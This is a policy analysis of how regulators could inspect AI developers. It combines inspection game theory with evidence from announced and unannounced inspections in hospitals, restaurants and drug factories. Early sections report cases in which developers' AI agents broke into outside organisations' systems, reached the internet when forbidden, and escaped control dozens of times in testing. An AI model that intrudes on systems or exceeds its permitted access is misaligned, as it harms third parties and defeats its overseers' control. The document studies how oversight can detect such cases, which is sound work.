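| Inspector | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 2 | 0 |

Ten cases are too few to give meaningful percentages, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Irregular was investigating a fault in its own test environment, so it was not a fully detached evaluator.

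The four discoveries by companies also depended partly on outsiders. Hugging Face caught an attack that led OpenAI to make an announcement, which prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. The investigation of that attack also led to OpenAI's wider search for misconduct, which uncovered the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, both breaches might still be unknown.

Most victims were less alert than Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team and AI agents to help it. A government health agency never noticed its intruder, and neither did two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered.

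The zero for employees also needs a caveat, because employees may know of cases that have never reached the public. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but that information stayed inside the company. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites an OpenAI staffer who told *Time* magazine that the July attack felt like "a big warning shot" externally, and who then mentioned related incidents inside the company.

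### What a surprise visit would have needed

The Medicare breach is the case that inspectors would have been most likely to discover. For about four weeks, from 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI had a written record of the breach and the Australian government did not know about it. Inspectors who arrived in that period and asked for every security incident logged since June should have received the record, unless someone withheld it. An announced inspection might have worked nearly as well, because a company expecting that request would have had a strong reason to email the government before the inspectors came.

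Anthropic's breaches would have been much harder to find. An inspector who read the models' test instructions would have concluded that the models had no internet access, because the instructions said so. This was a mistake that nobody at the company knew about. Arriving unannounced gives inspectors little advantage over a company that isn't hiding anything, but testing the connection would have helped here.

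An inspector could also have looked for the incidents in the transcripts, which held evidence from April onwards. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs. If ten of them contained a break-in, an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 7 percent chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic found all three incidents in a day or two because it could search every run and knew what it was looking for. Before July, few inspectors would have thought to ask for that search.

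An inspector visiting OpenAI in June could have learned about the message board from the team that had seen it or from the logs. Interviewing the managers responsible for security might not have been enough, because they didn't understand the board's importance and could have answered every question honestly without mentioning it.

The choice of safeguards would have been easier to discover. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the agents' conduct as unsafe. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests without those guardrails to measure the models' full capabilities. An inspector could have learned this in an afternoon by asking which safeguards covered the tests. But because OpenAI had designed the tests this way, an inspector checking compliance might have noted the choice without pursuing it.

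The Medicare and wiki cases are the only ones with evidence that a company knew of a deviation for weeks while outsiders didn't, and the evidence in the wiki case is circumstantial. In most of the other cases with a known history, the people responsible either didn't know about the deviation or hadn't understood what colleagues had seen. To find such deviations, inspectors need to be able to search and test a company's systems, whether or not they arrive unannounced.

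### The cases nobody sees

No surprise safety visit is on record, so the zero in the inspectors' row doesn't show whether inspection works. Even a few visits that found nothing would be weak evidence that it fails. If each visit had a 30 percent chance of exposing a deviation, three visits would all find nothing about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

Regulators also had little opportunity to find deviations themselves. At least seven of the ten cases began before the AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, and those powers don't include visits. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

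The table is also a poor sample of deviations in general. A deviation appears in it only if somebody noticed it and somebody published it, and many probably go unnoticed or unpublished. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The table has only six rows on OpenAI, and not all of them involve a loss of control. Even the outside review of the July attack covered only the week OpenAI had specified, 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

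Under heavy pressure from the press and several governments, OpenAI searched billions of runs and published much of what it found. A developer that never searched its logs would have no rows in the table, however often its agents had escaped. OpenAI's six rows out of ten therefore don't show that it behaves worse than its rivals.

The table is also skewed toward certain kinds of deviation. Most of the cases involve AI agents breaking into somebody else's computers, which creates a victim and leaves records on machines the developer doesn't control. The table includes no case of a developer skipping a required test before letting its staff use a new model, or carrying out a larger training run than it had declared. Such deviations harm no outsider directly and needn't trigger an alert, so they could be common and still go unnoticed. An inspector inside the company would be better placed to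 find them than any victim or journalist.

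## When does the threat of inspection change conduct, and when only the records?

A developer that knows inspectors may come will change its conduct if it expects to lose less by complying than by either risking getting caught or hiding the evidence. If it expects to lose least by hiding the evidence, more frequent inspections will improve its records but not its conduct. Economists and mathematicians have studied this choice for decades, but for nuclear material, factories and taxes rather than AI.

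### The inspection game

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the game theory of inspection to the arms control problems of the 1960s. In these games, an inspector who can't check everything faces a company that would gain by breaking a rule. Suppose a required safety test would delay a developer's new model and cost it €10 million. The fine for skipping the test is €50 million, and inspectors who visit detect a skipped test 80 percent of the time. If they visit with probability q, the expected fine for skipping the test is 0.8 × 50 × q, or 40q, in millions of euros. Once q exceeds 0.25, the developer does better to run the test.

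Now suppose that a visit costs the authority €2 million and that it values catching a violation at €25 million. If it always visited, the developer would comply and the authority would be paying to find nothing. If it then stopped visiting, the developer would start skipping tests, and visits would be worth paying for again. Both sides therefore randomise, because the other would exploit any fixed choice. The authority visits a quarter of the time, which makes complying and violating equally costly for the developer. The developer skips one test in ten, which makes the expected value of a visit equal to its cost (0.1 × 0.8 × 25 = 2).

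Doubling the fine would not reduce violations in this game. The authority would halve its visits, and the developer would still skip one test in ten, because that rate depends only on what a visit costs the authority and what the authority can expect to gain from it.

The outcome is better if the authority can bind itself to a schedule. If it commits to visiting slightly more than a quarter of the time, whether or not it expects to find anything, complying is always the developer's best option. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this as "inspector leadership". The inspector keeps the same random schedule, but the company obeys the rules instead of risking being caught.

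In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the company knows how many are left. If there is one visit in twelve months and the penalty equals the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should come in each of the first eleven months with a probability of 1 in 13, according to von Stengel's formula. That leaves a 2 in 13 chance that the visit is still unused in the last month. If the visit comes in February, the company faces no further inspection in the remaining ten months. Even a committed inspector secures good conduct only while visits remain. An authority that plans to inspect each developer once a year should therefore keep the right to return and sometimes use it.

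### What concealment changes

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend money to make detection less likely, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. With that option, a developer has three costs to compare:

- Complying costs c.
- Violating openly costs q·d0·F, where q is the chance of an inspection, d0 is the chance that inspectors detect a violation nobody has hidden, and F is the fine.
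- Violating and concealing costs k + q·d1·F, where k is the cost of concealment and d1 is the chance of detection that remains.

With the same numbers as above (c = 10, F = 50, d0 = 0.8), suppose that concealment costs 2 and cuts the chance of detection to 0.2. Open violation still costs 40q, while concealed violation costs 2 + 10q. When inspections are rare, the developer violates openly because concealment isn't worth the expense. It conceals once q rises above about 0.07, and continues to until q reaches 0.8. Doubling the inspection rate from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore double the authority's spending without changing the developer's conduct.

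Surprise could make concealment harder and less effective. The developer would have to keep its false files ready all year, and it would have no time to brief staff or remove logs that contradict the files. If k rises to 6 and d1 to 0.5, the developer complies from q = 0.25, and concealment is never its best choice. The table shows the inspection rates at which the developer makes each choice, in this case and under some other changes.

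| Case | Violates openly | Conceals | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment impossible | Below 0.25 | Never | From 0.25 |
| Cheap concealment (k = 2, d1 = 0.2) | Below 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Only k rises, to 6 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |
| Only d1 rises, to 0.5 | Below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.32 | Above 0.32 |
| Surprise raises both | Below 0.25 | Never | From 0.25 |
| Cheap concealment, fine doubled to 100 | Below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |
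| Cheap concealment, extra fine of 50 for forgery | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |

The developer never gains from concealment if k is at least c × (1 − d1/d0). When concealment is cheap, this threshold is 7.5 and k is only 2. With surprise inspections, the threshold falls to 3.75 and k is 6, which meets the condition. The fine for the violation itself isn't part of the condition, so raising it can't remove the range of inspection rates at which the developer prefers to hide. It only shifts that range to lower rates. Doubling the fine makes a concealing developer comply at an inspection rate of 0.5, but at a rate of 0.05 it leads an open violator to start concealing, which makes the violation harder for the authority to detect.

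The formula also helps to explain why advance notice matters. It includes k whether or not inspectors come, because a company that can't foresee a visit has to doctor its files beforehand. A company with two weeks' notice can wait until the visit is announced, so concealment costs it q × (k + d1·F), or 12q here. That is less than the cost of open violation at every inspection rate, and less than the cost of compliance until q reaches 0.83. If the inspectors look only at current practice, the developer could instead run its tests properly for just those two weeks, which would cost at most 10q, even less than concealment.

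This assumes that surprise raises k and d1, which depends on how a company hides things. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) note in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* that Volkswagen developed software to evade emission tests. A Newswise notice about research into factory audits mentions software that produces two sets of reports. Surprise changes little against a company with such a tool, and the authority returns to the situation in the second row of the table.

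The example also gives the developer only one rule to break, so hiding can't make its conduct any worse. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, drop that restriction. Their supplier chooses how much care to take to prevent harm and how much effort to put into hiding information to pass its customer's audit. They identify a "backfiring condition" under which more auditing leads the supplier to hide more and take less care. The condition holds whenever hiding is likely to succeed, because a supplier that expects its hiding to work has less to gain from being safe when the auditor comes. They cite only anecdotal evidence that this is common among suppliers. Nobody has measured it among AI developers, but their result is a reason to improve detection before increasing the number of visits.

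### Penalties for forgery and discounts for disclosure

An authority can also punish concealment itself by adding a fine G to F when inspectors see through it. Concealment then costs k + q·d1·(F + G). With cheap concealment and G = 50, the developer complies from q = 0.4 instead of 0.8. For q between 0.07 and 0.1, it violates openly instead of concealing the violation. Its conduct is no better in that range, but an inspection now has an 80 percent chance of detecting the violation.

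To eliminate concealment altogether, the extra fine would have to be 110, more than twice the fine for the violation. It has to be so large because the developer expects to pay it in only one inspection out of five. If inspectors could raise d1 to 0.5, say by comparing the company's files with a cloud provider's logs, an extra fine of 14 would be enough. The penalty for forgery and the ability to detect it therefore work much better together. (EU law sets a lower maximum fine for a misleading reply about an AI system than for defying an inspection, so it makes little use of this effect.)

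Plambeck and Taylor warn that penalising a supplier for trying to deceive an auditor can backfire too. The example can't reproduce this because it fixes the cost and quality of concealment, whereas a real company facing a higher penalty for forgery might pay for better forgeries. In a working version of the paper, Plambeck and Taylor also question making deception harder, which they count among the "obvious approaches". Their doubt would apply to surprise visits as well.

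Authorities can instead make it less costly for organisations to report their problems. Wang and colleagues model an organisation that discovers a problem only it knows about, much as OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its own logs. The organisation can report the problem, fix it quietly or try to evade the audit. In the best policy they find, the authority inspects and also pays part of the repair cost when the organisation reports promptly. The authority keeps the organisation's costs from exceeding the cost of evasion, since the organisation would otherwise evade.

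In the example, at an inspection rate of 0.3, a developer that has already broken the rule can hide the violation at a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. It will report the violation only if the fine and other costs of reporting total less than 5, a tenth of the full fine. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy that usually reduces the penalty for companies that report hazardous incidents themselves.

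The discount for self-reporting should shrink the longer a company waits. In *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), a company that falls out of compliance is tempted to say nothing and hope to recover before the next inspection, so the regulator gives a larger discount for an earlier report. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have had a reason to report the Medicare breach as soon as the company had documented it.

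### When predictable visits are better

Random visits generally work better when companies can conceal problems. Wang and colleagues find that audits should be random unless evasion is both costly and unreliable and the company can't afford to fix the problem on its own. But in several situations an authority does better to tell companies what it will check, or when.

When inspectors are scarce, announcing which runs they might check can increase compliance. Suppose a developer does 100 training runs a year and the authority can check ten. The developer complies on a run only if the chance of a check is at least 0.25. If the inspectors draw ten runs from all 100, the chance is 0.1, and the developer breaks the rules on every run. If they announce that they will draw only from the 40 largest, the chance for those is 0.25, and the developer complies on all 40. It still breaks the rules on the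 other 60, as it would have without the announcement.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) makes this argument with speeding drivers and school tests. Incentives should be concentrated where effort is hard, so a teacher should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly finds that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of heavy surveillance. Neither result supports announcing the inspection date to a company that can hide its violations. In the example where concealment is easy, the developer complies only where the chance of a check is at least 0.8, so ten checks would secure compliance in twelve runs instead of 40.

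Authorities also inspect to gather information. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a company that wants a good reputation and a regulator that wants both good conduct and information. Fixed dates encourage temporary compliance, which the paper calls "window dressing". Random visits avoid this, but one may come a week after the last, when there is little new to learn. If the regulator mainly needs to motivate the company, it should inspect at random. If the company has its own reasons to be careful and the regulator mainly needs to know about hazards, periodic reviews are better. The paper's example for random inspection is restaurant hygiene. Its example for periodic review is aircraft, which American rules require operators to check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

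Where both aims matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture. After an inspection, a company gets a fixed period without another. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some of these companies at once and puts the rest into a pool, from which it draws companies to inspect at a constant rate. The fixed period avoids wasting visits, but it lets a company infer that it is safe from inspection for now, which a company in the pool can never do.

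The best timing for inspections also depends on the work. Achim and Knoepfle report Ball and Knoepfle's finding that random inspections motivate best when the task is to avoid a breakdown, and predictable ones when the task is to achieve a breakthrough. A company that neglects maintenance may have an accident before a distant inspection date arrives, so that date deters it less than a visit that could come tomorrow. Neglecting a research project only makes it last longer, so the company is sure to face an inspection on a fixed date. Keeping AI agents contained and their monitors switched on is maintenance, so visits to check it should be random. If a developer has promised to build a new safeguard by next summer, an inspection scheduled for then is fine.

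Finally, random inspection requires an authority that carries out the inspections it promises. Inspectors who expect to find nothing are tempted to skip the visit and save the money. If the dates are random, a company can't easily tell a skipped visit from chance, so the authority can skip inspections for a long time before anyone notices. Achim and Knoepfle therefore conclude that a regulator who can't commit to a random schedule should inspect at fixed intervals, because companies will see at once if it doesn't come. A regulator that can commit gets the same compliance at lower cost with random inspections. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body draw up the schedule and another carry it out, or sampling companies in a way that outsiders can verify from public records.

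### Checking what is easy to measure

Inspectors can check whether a test report exists more easily than whether the testers tried hard to make the model misbehave. If a missing report brings a fine and a half-hearted test doesn't, a safety team with limited hours will spend more of those hours on reports. Even if every report is accurate, the threat of inspection has then moved effort from testing to paperwork.

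Chilean public bodies responded to audits by holding fewer auctions, because auditors checked auctions more than other purchases. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz studied this in *Distortion by Audit* by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and detected twice as many infractions. Suppliers to audited bodies then faced less competition, and existing suppliers won more often. The audits therefore discouraged a procedure meant to protect public money.

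A developer could respond in the same way if inspectors concentrated on formal launches. Staff who wanted to use a new model without the paperwork could call their use an experiment, and the number of launches with incomplete files would fall. To prevent this, inspectors would have to sample from all computing jobs that ran a model, including those the developer never classified as launches.

### How well the model fits AI developers

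An authority could visit all of the dozen or so important developers each year, but q in the formulas is the chance that inspectors check the particular thing the developer did wrong. If they visit once a year and examine five of 100 training runs, q for each run is 0.05, and the developer in the example would violate openly. A software search covering every run would bring q close to 1, though d0 would then depend on how reliably the search detects violations.

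Some rules also cost much less to follow than others. If switching a monitor back on costs 1 instead of 10, concealment, at 2, costs more than complying, and an inspection rate of 0.025 is enough to secure compliance. The threat of inspection should therefore work well for safeguards that cost little, whether or not the inspections are a surprise.

Duties are harder to enforce when they are expensive to meet. EU law caps the fine over a general-purpose model at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. If a required test delayed a major release and cost that company €700 million in lost business, paying the fine would be cheaper, even if inspectors were certain to come and detect the violation. Achim and Knoepfle similarly prove that below a certain maximum penalty, no inspection schedule can secure full effort, even if everybody could see at all times whether the company complied.

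However, F should include more than the fine, because a finding may also lead to lawsuits, a forced withdrawal of the product and lost customers. Varas and colleagues assume that companies care more about reputation than fines, which may be true of AI developers that sell to banks and governments. An authority could use this concern by publishing what its inspectors find. But Plambeck and Taylor say that publishing negative reports can increase hiding, so publication too works best where concealment is difficult.

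Vague rules weaken the threat further, especially where records are easy to doctor. A careful developer and its inspector may disagree about what a loosely worded safety framework requires. Suppose that inspectors wrongly fine a compliant developer in one visit out of ten. Complying then costs 10 + 5q. With cheap concealment, hiding costs 2 + 10q, which is less at every possible inspection rate q, so the developer would never choose to comply. With the surprise values of k and d1, it would still comply at inspection rates above about 0.29.

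A developer may also not know that it has broken a rule. Anthropic, for example, didn't know it had broken one when its test machines had an internet connection. A developer can't weigh the consequences of a violation it is unaware of. The threat of inspection might lead it to search its logs, but a search creates a written record that inspectors could later demand, while a developer that never searches has no findings to hide. If authorities want developers to search, they have to require it or treat violations that developers find and report more leniently than those that inspectors find.

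## Do unannounced inspections find more than announced ones?

Unannounced inspections find more than announced ones when a company could fix the problem before an announced visit and has good reason to. In restaurants and food factories, inspectors find clearly more breaches when they arrive unannounced. In hospitals, nursing homes and drug factories, most comparisons show little or no difference. Nobody has compared the two at AI developers, so the results from other industries mainly help us work out what a developer could change if it had a warning.

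### Hospitals, nursing homes and drug factories

The best-designed comparison is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys, the accreditors' term for inspections. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its management and the surveyors, and expected the surveyors to spend the two days before the meeting on its wards. The surveyors did so at 11 hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other 12. Each team of a nurse and a doctor checked 113 indicators on matters such as patient identification and the handling of medicines.

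The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 percent of unannounced checks and 96.5 percent of announced ones. Ehlers and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 points more non-compliance in the unannounced group to 1.3 points less, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This rules out the rise in non-compliance from 5 to 10 percent that the researchers had planned for, but not a smaller effect that an inspectorate would still care about. Non-compliance in the announced group was only 3.5 percent, so if unannounced inspections had found 30 percent more non-compliance, the figure would have risen by about one percentage point, well inside the interval. The worst grade, "failure of implementation", was more common in the unannounced group, at 1.35 percent of checks against 0.94 percent. Ehlers and colleagues didn't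 test that difference separately, and a few poor hospitals in one group could account for it.

Hospital managers who knew the inspection date also had no formal incentive to prepare, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or count them towards accreditation. If nobody prepares for an announced visit, inspectors see ordinary practice, as they would on an unannounced one. Ehlers and colleagues considered whether managers tired of accreditation paperwork had done nothing to prepare, but could not verify this.

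Two Dutch studies reached similar results. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited nursing homes first without notice and later with notice. The surprise visits did not reveal more or different risks, but they gave inspectors a better view of residents' care. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised. The order of the visits makes the result harder to interpret. Homes had time to fix problems exposed by the first visit, which should have favoured the surprise visits, but inspectors may also have known better where to look on the second, which would have favoured the announced ones.

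The other Dutch study is closer to AI development, because it concerns technical companies with elaborate internal controls. The national public health institute, RIVM (2013), studied 60 of the roughly 300 drug manufacturers in the Netherlands and found that unannounced inspections produced the same findings as announced ones. RIVM thinks the most likely reason is the companies' strict quality control. It also notes that inspectors who arrive unannounced may find the relevant staff away or production stopped.

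*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) reviews a 2012 Australian trial by Greenfield and colleagues, which gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices two days' notice of an accreditation survey. They normally had between four months and a year to prepare. Their overall ratings were similar at short notice, but more of them fell below the accreditation threshold, largely because they did worse on clinical standards. The trial compared each organisation with its own previous survey and didn't assign anyone at random, so changes over time or self-selection might explain part of the result.

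Hinchcliff and colleagues also describe a 1996 American study of childcare centres by Fiene. Centres that had done well in an announced inspection did equally well in an unannounced one within six months, while those that had done badly did even worse. Unannounced inspections may therefore find the most additional problems at companies that already do badly in announced ones, and an average across all companies could hide this.

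Australia has since made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the protocol for a study of the change. The Dutch health inspectorate now generally inspects unannounced. For some of its work it compromises, according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, by announcing a theme, such as hygiene in operating theatres, and then making surprise visits over the following months. Neither country had strong evidence that unannounced inspections find more, but RIVM found that inspectors spend less time planning them, and Klerks and colleagues found that they place less burden on the homes.

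### What restaurants can fix in 84 minutes

All routine restaurant inspections in Las Vegas are officially unannounced, but some restaurants can find out about them in advance. Casinos, hotels and shopping malls often house several restaurants, and an inspector may visit them one after another. The first restaurant has no warning, but the others can hear that an inspector is in the building, and their own inspections begin on average about 84 minutes after the inspector arrives.

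Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used this to measure the effect of a short warning. He compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants from 2014 to 2020. Restaurants inspected later received 5.73 demerits (penalty points) on average. Being inspected first added 1.19 demerits, or 21 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.74. Inspectors also found 31 percent more critical violations, those most directly connected with food poisoning, when they inspected a restaurant first.

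In the raw figures, restaurants that were inspected first had 46 percent more demerits. More than half of that gap arose because the restaurants that tended to be inspected first were worse anyway, and comparing each restaurant with itself removes this part of the gap. Makofske also checked whether inspectors grew tired during a shift or began with restaurants they suspected, and neither explained the result.

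He then sorted the violations by how quickly staff could fix them. When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors found 26 percent more lapses that a manager could stop by reminding staff of the rules, such as failing to wash their hands. The increase was 18 percent for a broader group that also included dirty work surfaces and badly stored food. It was only 5 percent, close to zero, for violations that nobody could fix the same day, such as bad plumbing or a pest infestation.

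An earlier study of Los Angeles restaurants, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), found a smaller effect. Surprise inspections found 7.75 percent more violations than forewarned ones, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind. The data gave the dates of inspections but not the times, so when several restaurants in a building were inspected on the same day, Makofske couldn't tell which came first and had to count them all as forewarned. This probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

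The gap was much larger in Finnish food factories, though the evidence for its cause is weaker. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) examined planned inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants from 2016 to 2019. Inspectors found problems serious enough to impair food safety or mislead consumers in 16.4 percent of 828 unannounced inspections and 6.7 percent of 2,929 announced ones, a ratio of 2.4.

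The ratio also varied with what inspectors were looking at:

| Item inspected | Serious problems, unannounced relative to announced |
|---|---|
| Display of the last inspection report | 11.7 times as common |
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 times |
| Staff's protective clothing | 7.8 times |
| Cleanliness of surfaces and equipment | 4.9 times |
| Maintenance of buildings | 3.1 times |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.2 times |

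The items at the top of the table are mostly the easier ones to fix. A plant can hand out clean coats in a few minutes, but it can't quickly produce a year of test samples it never took.

These inspections were not assigned at random, and inspectors may have kept surprise visits for plants they distrusted. Such selection can greatly inflate a raw difference, as it did in Las Vegas. Kosola and colleagues included only plants whose previous overall grade was good or excellent, which reduced this problem but couldn't remove it. The ratio of 2.4 therefore probably overstates the effect of surprise itself.

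### The American drug regulator in India and China

The largest current shift to unannounced inspection is in the drug industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American factories without warning but has often given foreign ones weeks to prepare. It first tried dropping the long notice in India in 2014 and 2015. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*, a trade-press account, reports that the surprise visits revealed significant problems but that the agency ended the programme.

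The agency began a second pilot in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023 to settle the question. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes plans for a statistically rigorous comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. According to NSF's *US FDA* (2025), inspectors had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India by May 2024, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. That left only 20 announced inspections in India for comparison. If about 7 percent of inspections end in the most serious classification, as they did in India in 2024, only one or two of those 20 would have. That is too few for any statistical method to show much, though comparing milder findings might have shown more.

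The agency completed an evaluation of the first Indian phase in April 2023, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In January 2025 it was still evaluating interim results, Pharma Manufacturing reported. In May 2025 it announced that it would extend unannounced inspections to other countries.

The announcement gave no findings from the pilot. It said instead that inspectors had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign firms had advance warning. This comparison is between countries, so it doesn't show whether unannounced inspections find more. If notice were the only difference between the two groups, the figures would suggest that announced inspections find more.

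The FDA has since made unannounced inspections its normal practice in India. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that 87 percent of the agency's audits there were unannounced in the latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent the year before. The share of inspections with serious findings fell, though it should have risen if surprise exposed many more serious violations. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) counts 20 cases of the most serious classification in 284 inspections of drug plants in 2024 (7.0 percent), and 11 in 212 in 2025 (5.2 percent).

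The fall isn't good evidence against surprise inspections either. There are so few cases that it could easily be chance, and the data on notice cover fiscal years while the data on findings cover calendar years. An analyst quoted by Rediff thinks that weaker plants had already dropped out. The improvement also appears to have begun long before the change in notice. Singh's *Indian pharma sector's regulatory violation instances fell 11% in '24* gives an industry association's figures, which are counted differently and fell from 23 percent in 2014 to 11 percent in 2024.

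Milder deficiencies, which the agency leaves companies to correct voluntarily, rose from 37 percent of inspections in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, according to Rediff's figures. An increase would be expected if surprise mostly caught small, easily fixed lapses, but this difference, too, could be due to chance.

### Good conduct while inspectors are in the building

An unannounced inspection is a surprise only until the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has made unannounced visits since 2006, and each hospital can expect one every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during those visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues' summary, mortality was lower among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks than among the 1,462,339 in the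 other weeks, a small but statistically significant difference after adjustment for patients' clinical and social characteristics.

Hospitals can't produce that result by improving their paperwork, so some part of the care itself seems to have improved once staff knew that inspectors were present. An improvement that lasted into the weeks after the visit would have narrowed the gap, so the gap looks like temporary compliance. However, the comparison groups the weeks before and after the visit together, so it can't show exactly when the improvement ended.

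This means that by the second day of a surprise visit, an inspector may already be seeing better than ordinary practice. Evidence from the Las Vegas restaurants suggests that practice can improve within an hour or two. Makofske therefore recommends sending several inspectors to a large building at once, as the city's health district occasionally does, so that more inspections can begin before staff hear about the visit.

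Hinchcliff and colleagues note that unannounced surveys are also vulnerable to tip-offs. A company that receives an accurate tip-off can prepare as it would for an announced visit, while the inspectors believe they are seeing ordinary practice. This is worse for the authority than announcing the visit to everyone.

Compliance may also decline slowly between visits. Kosola and colleagues found that Finnish inspections that found serious problems came after intervals 5.9 percent longer than those before inspections that found full compliance, measured against each plant's own usual interval. At the average interval of 137 days, the difference is about eight days. The association is statistically significant but too weak to suggest that inspecting slightly more often would greatly change a plant's conduct.

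### Does inspection improve results at all?

Many of the serious problems that inspectors find in Finland are still there when they return to check. Where a plant had failed on its own sampling and tests, the problem was uncorrected in 49 percent of cases. For building maintenance, the figure was 36 percent. These are among the items on which surprise made the least difference, presumably because they are hard to fix both before and after a visit.

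Better evidence would come from comparing outcomes, such as injuries or deaths, between inspected organisations and similar ones that aren't inspected. Healthcare has little evidence of this kind. Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, reviewed whether external inspection improves care and included only two studies, one from South Africa and one from England (SUPPORT Summaries, 2016).

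Accreditation is broader than inspection, and the evidence on it is more plentiful and more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviews 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. Some of these studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied well with accreditation standards than at those that complied badly. But a well-run hospital is likely to comply better and have fewer deaths whether or not anyone inspects it.

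*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compares hospitals before and after accreditation and finds no significant improvement in the effectiveness, efficiency or safety of their care. Deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers suggest this might be because accredited hospitals received sicker patients, but they aren't confident in that explanation.

*The value of regulatory discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment in which some Indian factories received extra environmental inspections. According to Makofske, the study found that these factories were more likely to be cited for breaking emission standards. This finding alone doesn't show whether the extra inspections reduced pollution, because a factory can be cited without then polluting less.

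It also matters which companies get the extra visits. Inspectors often have some discretion over this, and many authorities concentrate on companies with a bad record. Makofske supports this approach but warns that it can go wrong if some companies can anticipate visits. Those companies will appear compliant, and the authority will spend its time on companies that are merely worse at anticipating inspections. An AI regulator that chose its targets from earlier inspection results could make the same mistake.

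### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Result without notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlers and colleagues | 23 Danish hospitals, assigned at random | 0.6 points less full compliance, not significant | Results had no consequences |
| Klerks and colleagues | Dutch nursing homes, visited both ways | No more or different risks, better view of care | Announced visit always came second |
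| RIVM | 60 Dutch drug manufacturers | Same findings | Probably reflects unusually strict internal controls |
| Greenfield and colleagues | 27 Australian health organisations, two days' notice | More below the threshold, mainly on clinical standards | No random assignment |
| Makofske | 1,312 Las Vegas restaurants, compared with themselves | 21 percent more demerits | Measures only a warning of an hour or two |
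| Kosola and colleagues | Finnish food plants | Serious problems 2.4 times as common | Inspectors chose when to give notice |

How quickly a company can change something explains much of the pattern. The clearest evidence is from Las Vegas, where the same restaurants under the same rules showed a large effect for dirty hands and almost none for bad plumbing. The Australian results point the same way, since how nurses hand over patients can change in two days, while a complaints procedure is much the same whenever inspectors look at it.

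But Danish wards could have changed quickly too, and surprise made no clear difference there. The consequences of a finding also seem to matter. A Las Vegas restaurant has to display its grade where customers come in, and must close immediately if it gets more than 40 demerits. The Danish hospitals faced no penalty or publicity, so they had little reason to prepare when warned of an inspection.

The larger the penalty for a bad finding, the harder a company will prepare for an announced inspection, and the less that inspection will reveal. An AI developer that faces a fine of hundreds of millions of euros is in the same position as the restaurants. If early inspections carry no penalties, the authority might find no difference between announced and unannounced visits, but it would be wrong to conclude that surprise will never matter.

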